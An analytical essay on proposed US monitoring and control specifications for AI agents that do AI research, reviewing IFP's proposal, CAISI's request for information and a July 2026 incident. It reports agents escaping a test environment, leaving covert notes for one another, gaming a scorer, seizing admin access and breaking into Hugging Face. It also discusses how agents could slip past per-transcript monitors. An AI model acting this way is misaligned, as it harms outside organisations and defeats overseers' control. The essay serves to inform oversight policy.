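# Monitoring and control requirements for AI agents that do AI research

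## Research agents and the proposal to regulate how they are watched

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it use tools and take actions over many steps. A research agent is an AI agent that does AI research by proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments or training models. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, now use research agents every day to help build their next models. Some of these agents run on models that the public cannot yet use. A company's use of its own models inside the company is called internal use, and outsiders know about it mainly from what the companies choose to publish.

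In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues proposed that the US government write "agent monitoring and control specifications" for AI agents that do AI research. Their paper, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, was written for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. It would assign the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. No such specification existed at the time, and the proposal for one is a single line. Anyone who wants to turn that line into rules has to start from what the agents do.

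### Inside a research agent

On its own, a model only turns text into more text. The software around it picks a command out of the model's output, runs it, and puts the result back into the model's input, and the model then writes the next command. The agent's tools are whatever those commands can reach, such as a code editor, a terminal, the company's code base or the web. A research agent's most important tool is the computing cluster, the large bank of chips on which the company trains its models. An agent with access to the cluster can start a training job that runs for hours and work on something else in the meantime.

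A company can run many copies of the same model at once, and an agent can start other agents to do parts of its task. The software can keep a transcript of each agent's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and outputs. These transcripts are the obvious thing to monitor, but each may cover only part of an experiment. A transcript shows the command that started a training job, but not necessarily what the job then did on the cluster. When one agent hands work to six others, the history of a single experiment is split across seven transcripts.

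### One experiment, from idea to result

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* splits the building of a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, sorts the work of the company's agents more finely, into six phases taken from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyze, and communicate.

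An invented example shows how the phases fit together. A team wonders whether a small model learns arithmetic faster when its training examples are sorted by difficulty. A researcher decides the question is worth two days of computing time. An agent designs a test with five training runs on sorted examples and five on shuffled ones, so that the result does not depend on one lucky run. The researcher reads the plan and corrects it. The agent then writes the code, starts ten jobs on the cluster, checks them every few minutes, restarts two that crash, and saves checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights at one moment in training. It compares the results and drafts a page reporting that sorting helped a little. The researcher reads the page and decides whether to try the idea on a bigger model.

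So a person decides which question to ask, whether the plan is sound, and what to do with the answer. This fits OpenAI's account, in which people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of what the company's agents wrote in August.

Between those three points, though, the agent made dozens of smaller choices. It chose which crashed runs to restart and which to leave out, when to stop training, and which score to put on the page. A researcher who reads only the page bases the final decision on the agent's account of the evidence. If that account is wrong, whether by mistake or by design, the researcher will probably not notice.

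### How much of the work agents do

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. At the company's public prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

At this ratio, if every researcher did nothing but watch one agent in real time, together they would see about a third of what the agents did. The calculation is crude, because people can skim a transcript faster than an agent produces it, but it is still a good reason to expect that software will have to do most of the monitoring.

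Running time is a poor measure of research done, and OpenAI's staff warned that overall progress would probably lag behind such numbers. The share of tasks that agents finish is a better measure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported the main estimates from a second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18. The estimated share of research tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

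An intervention here means that a person stepped in to steer, so the 46% does not measure whether anyone was watching. It would be the same whether someone read every line of a task that needed no steering or no one read any of it.

Anthropic says that Claude, its family of models, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work. Campbell (2026) reported the figure on September 17 in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. It is not comparable to OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on tasks of a certain length. More relevant here, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the share of work done by AI alongside measurements of how well the company oversees its agents' actions and how it divides its computing power.

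It is harder to tell whether all this makes AI improve faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the former pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and a guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Other reasonable ways of running the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot retrace METR's judgement. As Fist and colleagues noted, Epoch AI's independent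 benchmarks had shown no recent acceleration as of August.

Whatever the outcome of this dispute, the case for monitoring rules requires only that agents do a large share of the work and have access to code and computing clusters. The companies' own numbers are clear enough on that point.

### What IFP asked CAISI to write

The IFP proposal responds to an open letter of July 2026, in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development. Fist and colleagues found empirical support for the letter's claim that automation is advancing quickly, but weaker, mostly qualitative support for its claims about danger. In their view, automation could add risk by bringing dangers sooner and by leaving people with less oversight of the work. They cite an incident from the same month as evidence that companies already have trouble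 controlling new models. Unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face.

Their sixth recommendation, of 23, is that CAISI develop guidelines for managing the risks of rapid improvement in AI capabilities. The guidelines should cover at least seven things:

1. thresholds beyond which the risk from an AI system doing AI research is unacceptable;
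2. "if-then" commitments, under which reaching a certain capability or level of risk sets off a safeguard or a decision about release;
3. the levels of human oversight required during automated research, and also while continuously learning models are in use;
4. preferred techniques for security and for alignment, which is the work of making a model pursue the aims its developers intend;
5. the right division of resources between making models more capable and improving monitoring, control and alignment;
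6. lines of capability research that carry less risk;
7. agent monitoring and control specifications, building on information that CAISI is already gathering.

The information in the seventh item is the response to a January 2026 public notice in which CAISI asked for comments on the security of AI agents. CAISI should also take public input on the guidelines from American and foreign AI companies, supply-chain firms such as the chipmaker Nvidia, and outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo.

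Human oversight and agent monitoring appear as separate items, and the third item covers both research agents and continuously learning models, which pose rather different problems. A research agent uses a model whose training and testing are finished. A continuously learning model keeps changing through use, so the model in use in December may differ from the one that passed its tests in June. Fist and colleagues cover both in one line and do not explain what a "level" of oversight would be in either case.

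They give most weight to the first item. Crossing a risk threshold would prompt the government and companies to consider moving people and computing power from automated research to safety work, the spread of existing AI and the strengthening of society's defenses. Their illustrative examples of thresholds include a set rate of improvement from one model to the next and an AI system's discovery of an efficient attack on a widely used form of encryption. Experience so far suggests that it is hard to tell whether a threshold has been crossed. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers, who had seen the same confidential evidence as Anthropic, agreed with the company that its models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

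IFP asks for much less than the word "regulate" suggests. Fist and colleagues say they are not arguing that automation currently justifies putting such an approach into effect, or recommending that the government and AI companies commit to any particular guidelines. Nobody need follow the guidelines "to the letter". Fist and colleagues see the guidelines' main value in having government and industry plan for the aftermath of an explosion in capabilities before it happens.

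This is in some tension with the seventh item. A specification must be precise enough for an outsider to check whether a company met it, and people tend to put off the tedious, contentious work of making it precise when nothing depends on it. The two aims are compatible, since CAISI could draft an exact text years before any law or contract referred to it. But the single line in the proposal would also allow a planning exercise that produced only sensible principles, too vague for anyone to show that a company had broken them.

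### Monitoring, control and oversight

A specification must distinguish between monitoring, control and oversight, which people often use interchangeably. Monitoring is recording and examining what an agent does, during the work or afterwards. Control is limiting what an agent can do, or stopping it, whatever its aims. Oversight is the wider arrangement by which people review agents, hold someone responsible and change the rules.

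The distinction between control and oversight follows *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), which Manheim and Homewood wrote because laws and standards kept demanding "human oversight" without defining it. They separate the two by timing and level. Control happens before or during operation and is part of running the system. Examples are a sandbox that seals an agent off from the internet, a rule that blocks certain commands, and a shutdown procedure. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of management and policy, as with incident reviews, audits and liability. They call the two together supervision.

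Monitoring can serve either control or oversight, so it has no separate category in this scheme. A program that reads a research agent's commands is part of a control if it reads each command before it runs and can block it, but it is a tool of oversight if it reads the day's commands overnight and sends a list to a manager. The program may be identical in both cases. Manheim and Homewood make a similar point about a factory line with a human inspector at the end. Management can describe the inspector as part of the production system or as a check on it, and the choice affects how people run the line. They also observe that oversight meant to prevent harm must be backed by a control. An alert is of little use if whoever receives it cannot stop the agent.

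They are skeptical of the usual remedy, requiring a human to approve what the machine does, because a person whose job is to click "approve" makes an automatic process look supervised. They also argue that watching a language model change a complex system's code in real time is not meaningful oversight, because even the system's developers often do not understand the effects of a change.

That seems too strong for research agents as a class. The code for a small experiment can be short and readable, and people do intervene. OpenAI reports that in the first half of 2026, more than half of its agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. But a researcher steering an agent toward a working result is looking for problems that keep the experiment from running, and is less likely to notice a change that runs well but weakens a safeguard. A rule that required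 only "human involvement" would not distinguish between fixing experiments and checking for weakened safeguards.

### From a sentence to a specification

"Agents should be monitored" is a sentence that every AI company could endorse today, and no company could be shown to have violated it. To make it checkable, a drafter has to settle five things: which agents it covers, what triggers the duty, what the duty is, what evidence the company must keep, and who checks. One possible result:

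> This clause covers any AI agent that can start training jobs on a company's own computing cluster. The company must store the full transcript of each session and run a monitor over it. The monitor must examine at least 99% of sessions each quarter. Within ten minutes of an action that causes an alert, the alert must reach an employee who can stop the agent. The company must keep transcripts, monitor results and the times of alerts for one year. Each quarter, an outside assessor must draw 500 sessions at random from the cluster's access records and confirm that each has a transcript and a monitor result.

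The numbers are placeholders. Good ones would need evidence about how fast an agent can do damage and how much the monitoring costs.

The first sentence of the clause limits it to agents with access to the cluster, which an assessor can verify from a list of permissions. This test is narrower than the definition of "automated AI R&D" used by Fist and colleagues, which covers any use of AI to speed up AI research and would include a researcher asking a chatbot to fix a typo in a script. The narrower test would also miss some agents that matter, such as one that only writes code that a person later runs.

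The duty specifies two quantities, coverage and detection delay. Coverage is the share of agent activity that a monitor examines, here 99% of sessions. Detection delay is the time between an action and the moment someone able to stop the agent learns of it, here ten minutes for actions the monitor flags. A company could do well on one and badly on the other, for instance by examining every session a week late.

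The assessor samples sessions from the cluster's records because the monitor's own logs contain only the sessions it monitored, so a sample from them would show 100% coverage however many it had missed. The sample also needs to be large enough to detect a small gap. If the monitor had skipped 1% of sessions, the chance that a random sample of 500 would include none of the skipped ones is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. With a sample of 50, the chance would be about 60%, so finding no skipped sessions would be very weak evidence of full coverage.

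It is not settled who the assessor would be. Anthropic has announced plans to place independent evaluators inside the company with access to its systems, and Fist and colleagues want CAISI to be able to send its own staff into AI companies. Manheim and Homewood provide a form for documenting any method of supervision, with entries for its type and timing, the risks it addresses, the human's role, the conditions under which it works, the ways it can fail and the plan for reviewing it. The form would be useful to attach to a clause like this one. It has no entry for an outside checker, although Manheim and Homewood argue elsewhere that claims of supervision need public or externally reviewed documentation.

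A company could comply fully with the clause and still supervise its agents poorly. Where no better measure exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage by the detection rate and the remediation rate. If a monitor examines 99% of sessions and recognizes 80% of the harmful actions in them, and staff stop or undo half of those it recognizes, the product is 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.50, or about 0.40, so about six in ten harmful actions still take effect. The clause sets a figure only for coverage. An assessor could measure the detection rate by planting transcripts with known harmful actions and counting how many the monitor flags. The calculation also assumes that harmful actions are no more common in the unexamined 1% of sessions than elsewhere, but an agent that could tell which sessions went unexamined could concentrate its harmful actions there.

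## CAISI's 2026 request for information on AI agent security

The Institute for Progress (IFP) cites "ongoing CAISI information gathering" in its proposal and links the phrase to a notice of January 8, 2026 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) is a request for information (RFI), in which an agency publishes questions that anyone may answer. The comment period had already closed on March 9, five months before IFP made its proposal, and CAISI published a summary of the comments in May. The proposal therefore relies on a finished set of public answers, and a drafter can check how much of a specification they would support.

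### What CAISI asked

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), a post from the American National Standards Institute, it is the government's main point of contact for companies on testing and joint research. In the notice, CAISI set aside the flaws that agents share with other software and asked about risks that come from the model inside the agent. It named three:

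1. attacks on the model, either through its training data or through material it reads while working, such as a web page with hidden instructions (indirect prompt injection);
2. backdoors that someone has deliberately placed in a model;
3. uncompromised models that still threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of a system, for example by gaming their instructions or pursuing misaligned aims.

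The uncompromised model is the most difficult case for a company monitoring its own research agents, because there is no intruder to keep out. The company itself trained the model, gave it credentials and assigned it the work.

CAISI's wording covers only part of the problem, though. An agent could work hard on experiments that make models more capable and carelessly on experiments that test safeguards. This would badly mislead the company about its safeguards, but someone answering a question about security might not think to mention such an agent, because it leaks no data, damages no files and takes no system offline.

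The notice contains 24 lettered questions under five topics: threats, security practices, assessment, the environments where agents act, and other matters. CAISI asked respondents with limited time to focus on nine of them. Seven of the 24 bear closely on research agents. The table shows whether each of the seven was among those nine and whether Anthropic and OpenAI answered it under its own heading. The entries for Anthropic are based on the headings in its filing. The entries for OpenAI are based on a list in *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a report for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, that reviews the filings.

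| CAISI's question | Among the nine? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1(b) How do risks vary, including between internal and external use? | No | No | No |
| 1(e) Which risks are peculiar to systems of several agents? | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2(a) Which controls improve security, including human approval of consequential actions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2(b) How does the effectiveness of controls vary, including between internal and external use? | No | No | No |
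| 2(d) What is distinctive about patching and updating agents? | No | No | No |
| 4(b) How far can operators undo or roll back unwanted actions? | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4(d) How can operators monitor the environments where agents act? | Yes | No | Yes |

Neither company directly answered the questions on internal use or on updates. CAISI had told busy respondents that those questions could wait, so I would not call this evasion. Anthropic also discussed logging and irreversible actions under 2(a), but it mentioned its staff's use of agents mainly as evidence of productivity, reporting gains of roughly two to three times over a year.

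### Who answered, and what they wanted

Published counts of the comments differ by a factor of more than ten. Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than 930 organizations and individuals had submitted comments, based on the total in the government's public docket at the deadline. Wallsten and Oh Lam counted "over 80 substantive comments", using their own judgement of what was substantive. The highest document number in their links is 532, so the agency may have posted fewer documents than it received. They link mostly to comments from companies and trade groups and omit those from at least two nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute and CNAS, so when they write that "almost everyone" wanted something, they are mostly describing industry.

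CAISI summarized the responses in NIST AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help companies share information, and promote standards. These positions probably drew wide agreement because they don't commit anyone to specific action.

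The individual filings are more useful. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the most common position was that NIST should add agent-specific material to its existing frameworks instead of starting a new one. Filers also repeatedly asked for:

- a layer of fixed rules outside the model;
- an identity and limited credentials for each agent;
- the narrowest access that the task allows;
- monitoring during operation, with a way to roll actions back;
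- human oversight that increases with the stakes;
- standard methods of assessment.

The layer of fixed rules would be the easiest to apply to research agents. A program outside the model could refuse any command that copies model weights off the cluster, whatever reason the model gave. An assessor could test the rule by trying the forbidden command. Filers had good reason to want such a layer, since two of them cited attacks that got past models' own defenses more than 90% of the time. Monitoring is further behind. Partnership on AI, Splunk and the research center CSET all told CAISI that standards for logging and observing agents were underdeveloped.

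Respondents disagreed most over how specific any guidance should be. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted "performance-defining guidelines" and cited aviation, where regulators had set outcomes and left aircraft design to manufacturers. Two banking associations asked for voluntary, technology-neutral guidance. CCIA (2026), another trade group, warned that blanket rules could hold back useful agents without making anyone safer. Other responses recommended specific designs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposes a technical architecture for overseeing agents as they run, intervening, and reporting incidents. Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, wanted agents to run in virtual machines instead of containers, which share the core of the host's operating system.

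A clause that sets figures for coverage and detection delay would fit TechNet's aviation model rather well, because it specifies a result and lets the company choose the method. The trade groups' objection to prescriptive rules therefore does not extend to precise ones, although most of them would resist making any rule compulsory. The App Association also objected that guidance written for the largest companies could shut out small developers. That is a fair worry about agents in general, but it hardly applies to a clause limited to companies with their own training clusters.

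Filers also differed on human approval. ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta wanted a person to approve consequential actions, and Docusign described an agent renewing a million-dollar contract with no checkpoint. Anthropic (2026) gave approval of individual actions a smaller role, arguing that people get used to clicking through prompts when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session. It preferred that people review a plan before work starts and that the model ask when unsure and pause before actions that are hard to undo, with approval of single actions as a backstop. On the most complex tasks, Claude models asked for clarification on 16.4% of turns, more than twice the rate on the simplest tasks.

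That figure is encouraging for cases where an agent is honestly confused, but not for cases where it is pursuing an aim of its own, since it would then have no reason to ask. Reviewing a plan also does not cover the small choices the agent makes afterward.

### Harm without an intruder

Most filers regarded indirect prompt injection as the leading threat. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry-supported nonprofit, listed "rogue action" first among its four concerns, but named prompt injection as a core driver of it. Anthropic argued instead that, for agents that take consequential actions in the world, the central case is an agent that works properly and stays within its permissions but still does harm.

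In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In another, an agent barred from the personnel system works out people's salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information that it is allowed to read. Anthropic argued that these cases don't fit NIST's standard definition of a cybersecurity incident, which requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority", because the agents had authority and no data was stolen or damaged. It added that the seven sample incidents in NIST's guide to incident response all begin with "an attacker". Microsoft made much the same complaint about the definition.

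In AI research, for example, a company could tell an agent to raise a model's score on a test when the agent has permission to read the folder that holds the answers. The agent could then train the model on those answers, raising the score without breaking into anything or moving any files. A broad definition of "integrity" could cover the false result, but a security team looking for intruders would find nothing.

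However, Anthropic overstated its case by quoting only half of the definition. Under the other half, an occurrence also counts as an incident if it violates, or is about to violate, the law, security policies or acceptable use policies. If a company's policy barred agents from training on test answers, an agent that did so would cause an incident under the old definition too. Anthropic's argument still holds for routes that nobody thought to forbid, because agents find them and no company can write a policy against each one beforehand.

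NIST (2026) published an abstract by Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services for a May event on AI incidents. Saul similarly argued that every phase of the standard incident response plan needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an agent.

In October, CAISI released guidance written with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. By then CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" (SI) being the administration's new term for AI. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses the term "SI control incident" for harm without an intruder. In such an incident, agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and thereby compromise the means of human oversight or the explicit or implicit limits an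 operator has put on the task. It differs from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its data is the target, because an AI system is the source. The document also defines a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The definition covers the calendar message, the salaries and the test answers. It is also the clearest sign that guidance now addresses the risk from uncompromised models, one of three risks in the January notice. I doubt that the filings were the main reason. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the practices followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations.

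The definition needs to be more precise before it can trigger a legal or contractual duty. It sets no threshold for "significant", and the agencies left severity scores for the future. An outside assessor also cannot check a company against limits that are only implicit. A drafter could fix this by requiring the company to record each task's limits before the agent starts, which would build on the agencies' advice to give agents clear instructions about scope.

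The agencies treat an action that results from prompt injection as instructed, so it does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. Someone would therefore have to find out why an agent misbehaved before classifying the incident. A duty to alert staff within ten minutes should depend on what the agent did, with the cause determined later.

### Agents that misbehave only together

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argued that agents that each follow the rules can still produce harmful behavior when they interact, and that monitoring them one by one cannot detect it "by structural design". Higher coverage would not solve this problem, and a scheme that certified each agent separately would pass the whole system as secure.

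In AI research, for example, one agent might remove a safety test from the code because the test keeps timing out. A second agent sees that all the remaining tests pass and approves the code, and a third starts a training run with it. Each step looks reasonable in its own transcript, so a monitor that scores transcripts one at a time could examine all three without raising an alert.

The argument is correct about that kind of monitor, but not about monitoring in general. A monitor that read the three transcripts together could notice that the test had disappeared before the run began. For that, the company would need records of which agent started which, and which version of the code each one used.

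Outside checks need the same change. Suppose the company's agents run 10,000 sessions in a quarter and an assessor reads a random sample of 500. The chance that the sample includes all three of these sessions is about 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. To catch such problems, an assessor would have to sample whole experiments and read every session in each.

Anthropic described other ways problems can spread between agents. An agent may trust another agent's report more than a web page, so malicious text can gain credibility as agents pass it up the chain. When one agent delegates a task to another, the permissions that come with the task are often unclear. Agents also write to each other in ordinary language, which makes their messages hard to check with software. Anthropic said that separate agents can also improve security by keeping untrusted material away from the rest of the system.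 It opposed prescribing any particular arrangement so early.

Requiring linked records conflicts less with the Future of Life Institute's position than it appears to, because a company could keep them under any arrangement of agents and would not be locked into one design. In the October practices, the agencies went somewhat further and advised companies to restrict agents to intended communication channels where possible and to look for unauthorized ones.

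### From answers to guidelines

In its January announcement, NIST (2026) said that responses to the request, which were optional, would inform voluntary guidelines and CAISI's own research and evaluations. The laws that CAISI cited as its authority let NIST support research and best practices, compile data and help industry improve its products, but they do not make NIST a regulator.

CAISI and the rest of NIST have since published a lot about agents, but not all of it resulted from the RFI. According to Digital Policy Alert, CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, while the comment period was still open. The initiative aims to make agents secure and interoperable. The law firm Pillsbury described NIST's wider effort as focused on interoperability, identity and security controls, with further comment periods and listening sessions into April.

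In March came NIST AI 800-4, on monitoring AI systems after deployment. Its authors, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops in the spring of 2025 and a review of 87 papers. NIST's review board approved the text in February, before the RFI closed, so it is a separate source of evidence. They sorted monitoring into six kinds:

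- functionality (does the system still work as intended?);
- operations (is the service consistent?);
- human factors (is it transparent to people and of high quality?);
- security (can it withstand attack and misuse?);
- compliance (does it follow the rules that apply?);
- large-scale impacts (does it help people flourish?).

Rao and colleagues found that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary were only beginning to form. Practitioners had trouble keeping logs across distributed infrastructure and identifying deceptive behavior. They had not settled how often to monitor, or how to balance automated monitoring against human checks. The government document does not provide figures for coverage or detection delay that others could adopt.

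800-4 defines "post-deployment" as starting when a system goes into at least partial working operation. A research agent in use inside a company meets this definition, but the model it is training as its successor does not. If the agent slips something harmful into that model, 800-4 covers the agent's action but not the damaged model until the company puts the model to use.

In the autumn, NIST published more on agent identity and on attacks. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a NIST series on how agents prove who they are and what they may do. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and defenses against them, with comments due by December 18. Both subjects matter to a specification, since an assessor has to know which agent started which training job. But a taxonomy of attacks is of limited use when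 an agent misbehaves without having been attacked.

The October practices are the most relevant product so far. NIST, NSA and CISA arranged ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, checking that the monitors themselves work, and keeping evidence. Companies should pay particular attention to ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. This advice is harder to apply to research agents than to most others because their work is to start training jobs and run models, and a network rule that blocked the behavior outright would also block the research.

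According to Johnson, the agencies also cautioned companies against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, encouraged them to work with outside auditors, and wanted senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies relied almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because of the volume of data. Parnes (2026) argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims exposed. One of the ten practices concerns coordination with affected parties, but all ten are voluntary.

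The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they "may also apply" to those that deploy such agents. Their main subject is the agent under test, so only the "may also apply" wording covers a research agent that has passed its tests and now runs experiments every day.

Voluntary guidance can gain force in other ways. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to treat a published NIST standard as a benchmark of reasonable care, and they expect government buyers and insurers to write it into their terms. All three routes are weaker for research agents. A buyer can set conditions for a product, but a company does not sell the agents it uses internally. A negligence claim needs a victim, and there is usually none when an agent falsifies an experiment, unlike when it attacks an outside company. Insurers might care what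 the agents do, but they would need a way to find out.

In the web version of its report, the Institute for Progress (IFP) asks Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and recalls its earlier proposal for 184 staff. It expects managing automated research to take much more. IFP puts even more weight on CAISI's autonomy, including a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official, the power to place staff inside AI companies, and contracts under which CAISI could support better security and monitoring there. Such a contract could cite a monitoring specification, which would then bind the company that signed it without new regulation.

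### How well the answers fit research agents

The January notice contains no question about AI research. Agents that train models were in scope because they change things outside themselves, so companies could describe how they monitored such agents of their own, but CAISI gave them no particular reason to do so.

The request fits models that keep learning even less well. It covers agents that can make lasting changes outside the agent system, whereas learning is a lasting change inside it. The question about patching and updating comes closest, but an update is normally a developer's decision. Anthropic's filing is more relevant where it discusses agents that store notes for later use. Anthropic warned that an agent can save a mistaken inference, treat it as settled, and act on it long after the security checks on the original material. This warning concerns only stored memory, and a model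 whose weights change through use would leave no note for anyone to read.

The answers also became dated quickly, because two things changed after March. Anthropic wrote that month that the threats in its filing came from its own research and testing "rather than observed incidents", but the escapes that summer were such incidents. At OpenAI, agents' working time overtook that of the human researchers only in June.

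CAISI announced that it would post all relevant comments "without change or redaction" and told respondents to leave out confidential business information. This policy was reasonable for a public consultation, and it lets outsiders check CAISI's summary against the originals. But it also kept out the details that a specification most needs. A company that publicly admitted that its monitor missed a third of planted attacks, or that alerts took six hours to reach anyone, would help attackers and competitors. CAISI recognized this problem, since it asked which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities and how the parties could keep those disclosures secure.

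The government has also collected information from AI developers privately, by invoking the Defense Production Act in January 2024, but it never finalized the rule that would have made such reporting regular. If CAISI wanted more information, it could ask the handful of companies that run research agents on their own clusters what share of internal sessions a monitor examines, how long an alert takes to reach someone who can stop the agent, and how many planted harmful actions the monitor catches. To get useful answers, it would need to let the companies respond in confidence, and probably have someone from outside check the responses.

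## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The companies that answered CAISI's questions wrote little about how their own monitoring had failed. OpenAI disclosed much more after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) posted a short first statement on July 21. On August 26 it published a technical report and a companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. Many of the key events are timed to the minute, so people drafting requirements can check a proposed clause against a real failure.

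### The agents' assignment

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block such work so that it could measure the models' full ability. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. The other was an internal research model, never intended for release, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. METR estimates that the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

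The instructions required each agent to use only the specified flaw, which was probably impossible for many tasks. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

Within hours of making contact, the agents found a shortcut that produced the flags. They then spent days trying to get the flags accepted, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

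The agents were being tested, and none had been assigned AI research. The incident is still relevant to research agents because the trouble began in ordinary training runs in May and the agents eventually gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

### What happened, and who knew

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The server in the table supplied software packages to agents that had no internet access of their own.

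| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left notes for one another on an internal server and reached the internet through it | An internal OpenAI team saw the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the server | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
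| July 4–7 | Overloaded the server, which went down | Responders found the compromise, rebuilt the server and told its developer, JFrog, about the flaw; testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | |
| July 9 | Ran code in a system that another organization had set up on Modal, a cloud service | |
| July 10 | Found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet | |
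| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by unidentified AI agents; OpenAI, a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the runs |
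| July 20–21 | | OpenAI connected the two cases, told Hugging Face, and went public the next day |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 production machines, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a first foothold to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets the company hosts.

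Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Its software uses language models to sort security signals from routine noise, and a combination of those signals exposed the attack. The company reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that its own investigators had found. Hugging Face had already canceled them, which is how OpenAI realized the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

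The length of OpenAI's detection delay depends on the starting event. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, eight days after the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems, eleven and a half days after they regained internet access, and almost eight weeks after they first reached the internet in May.

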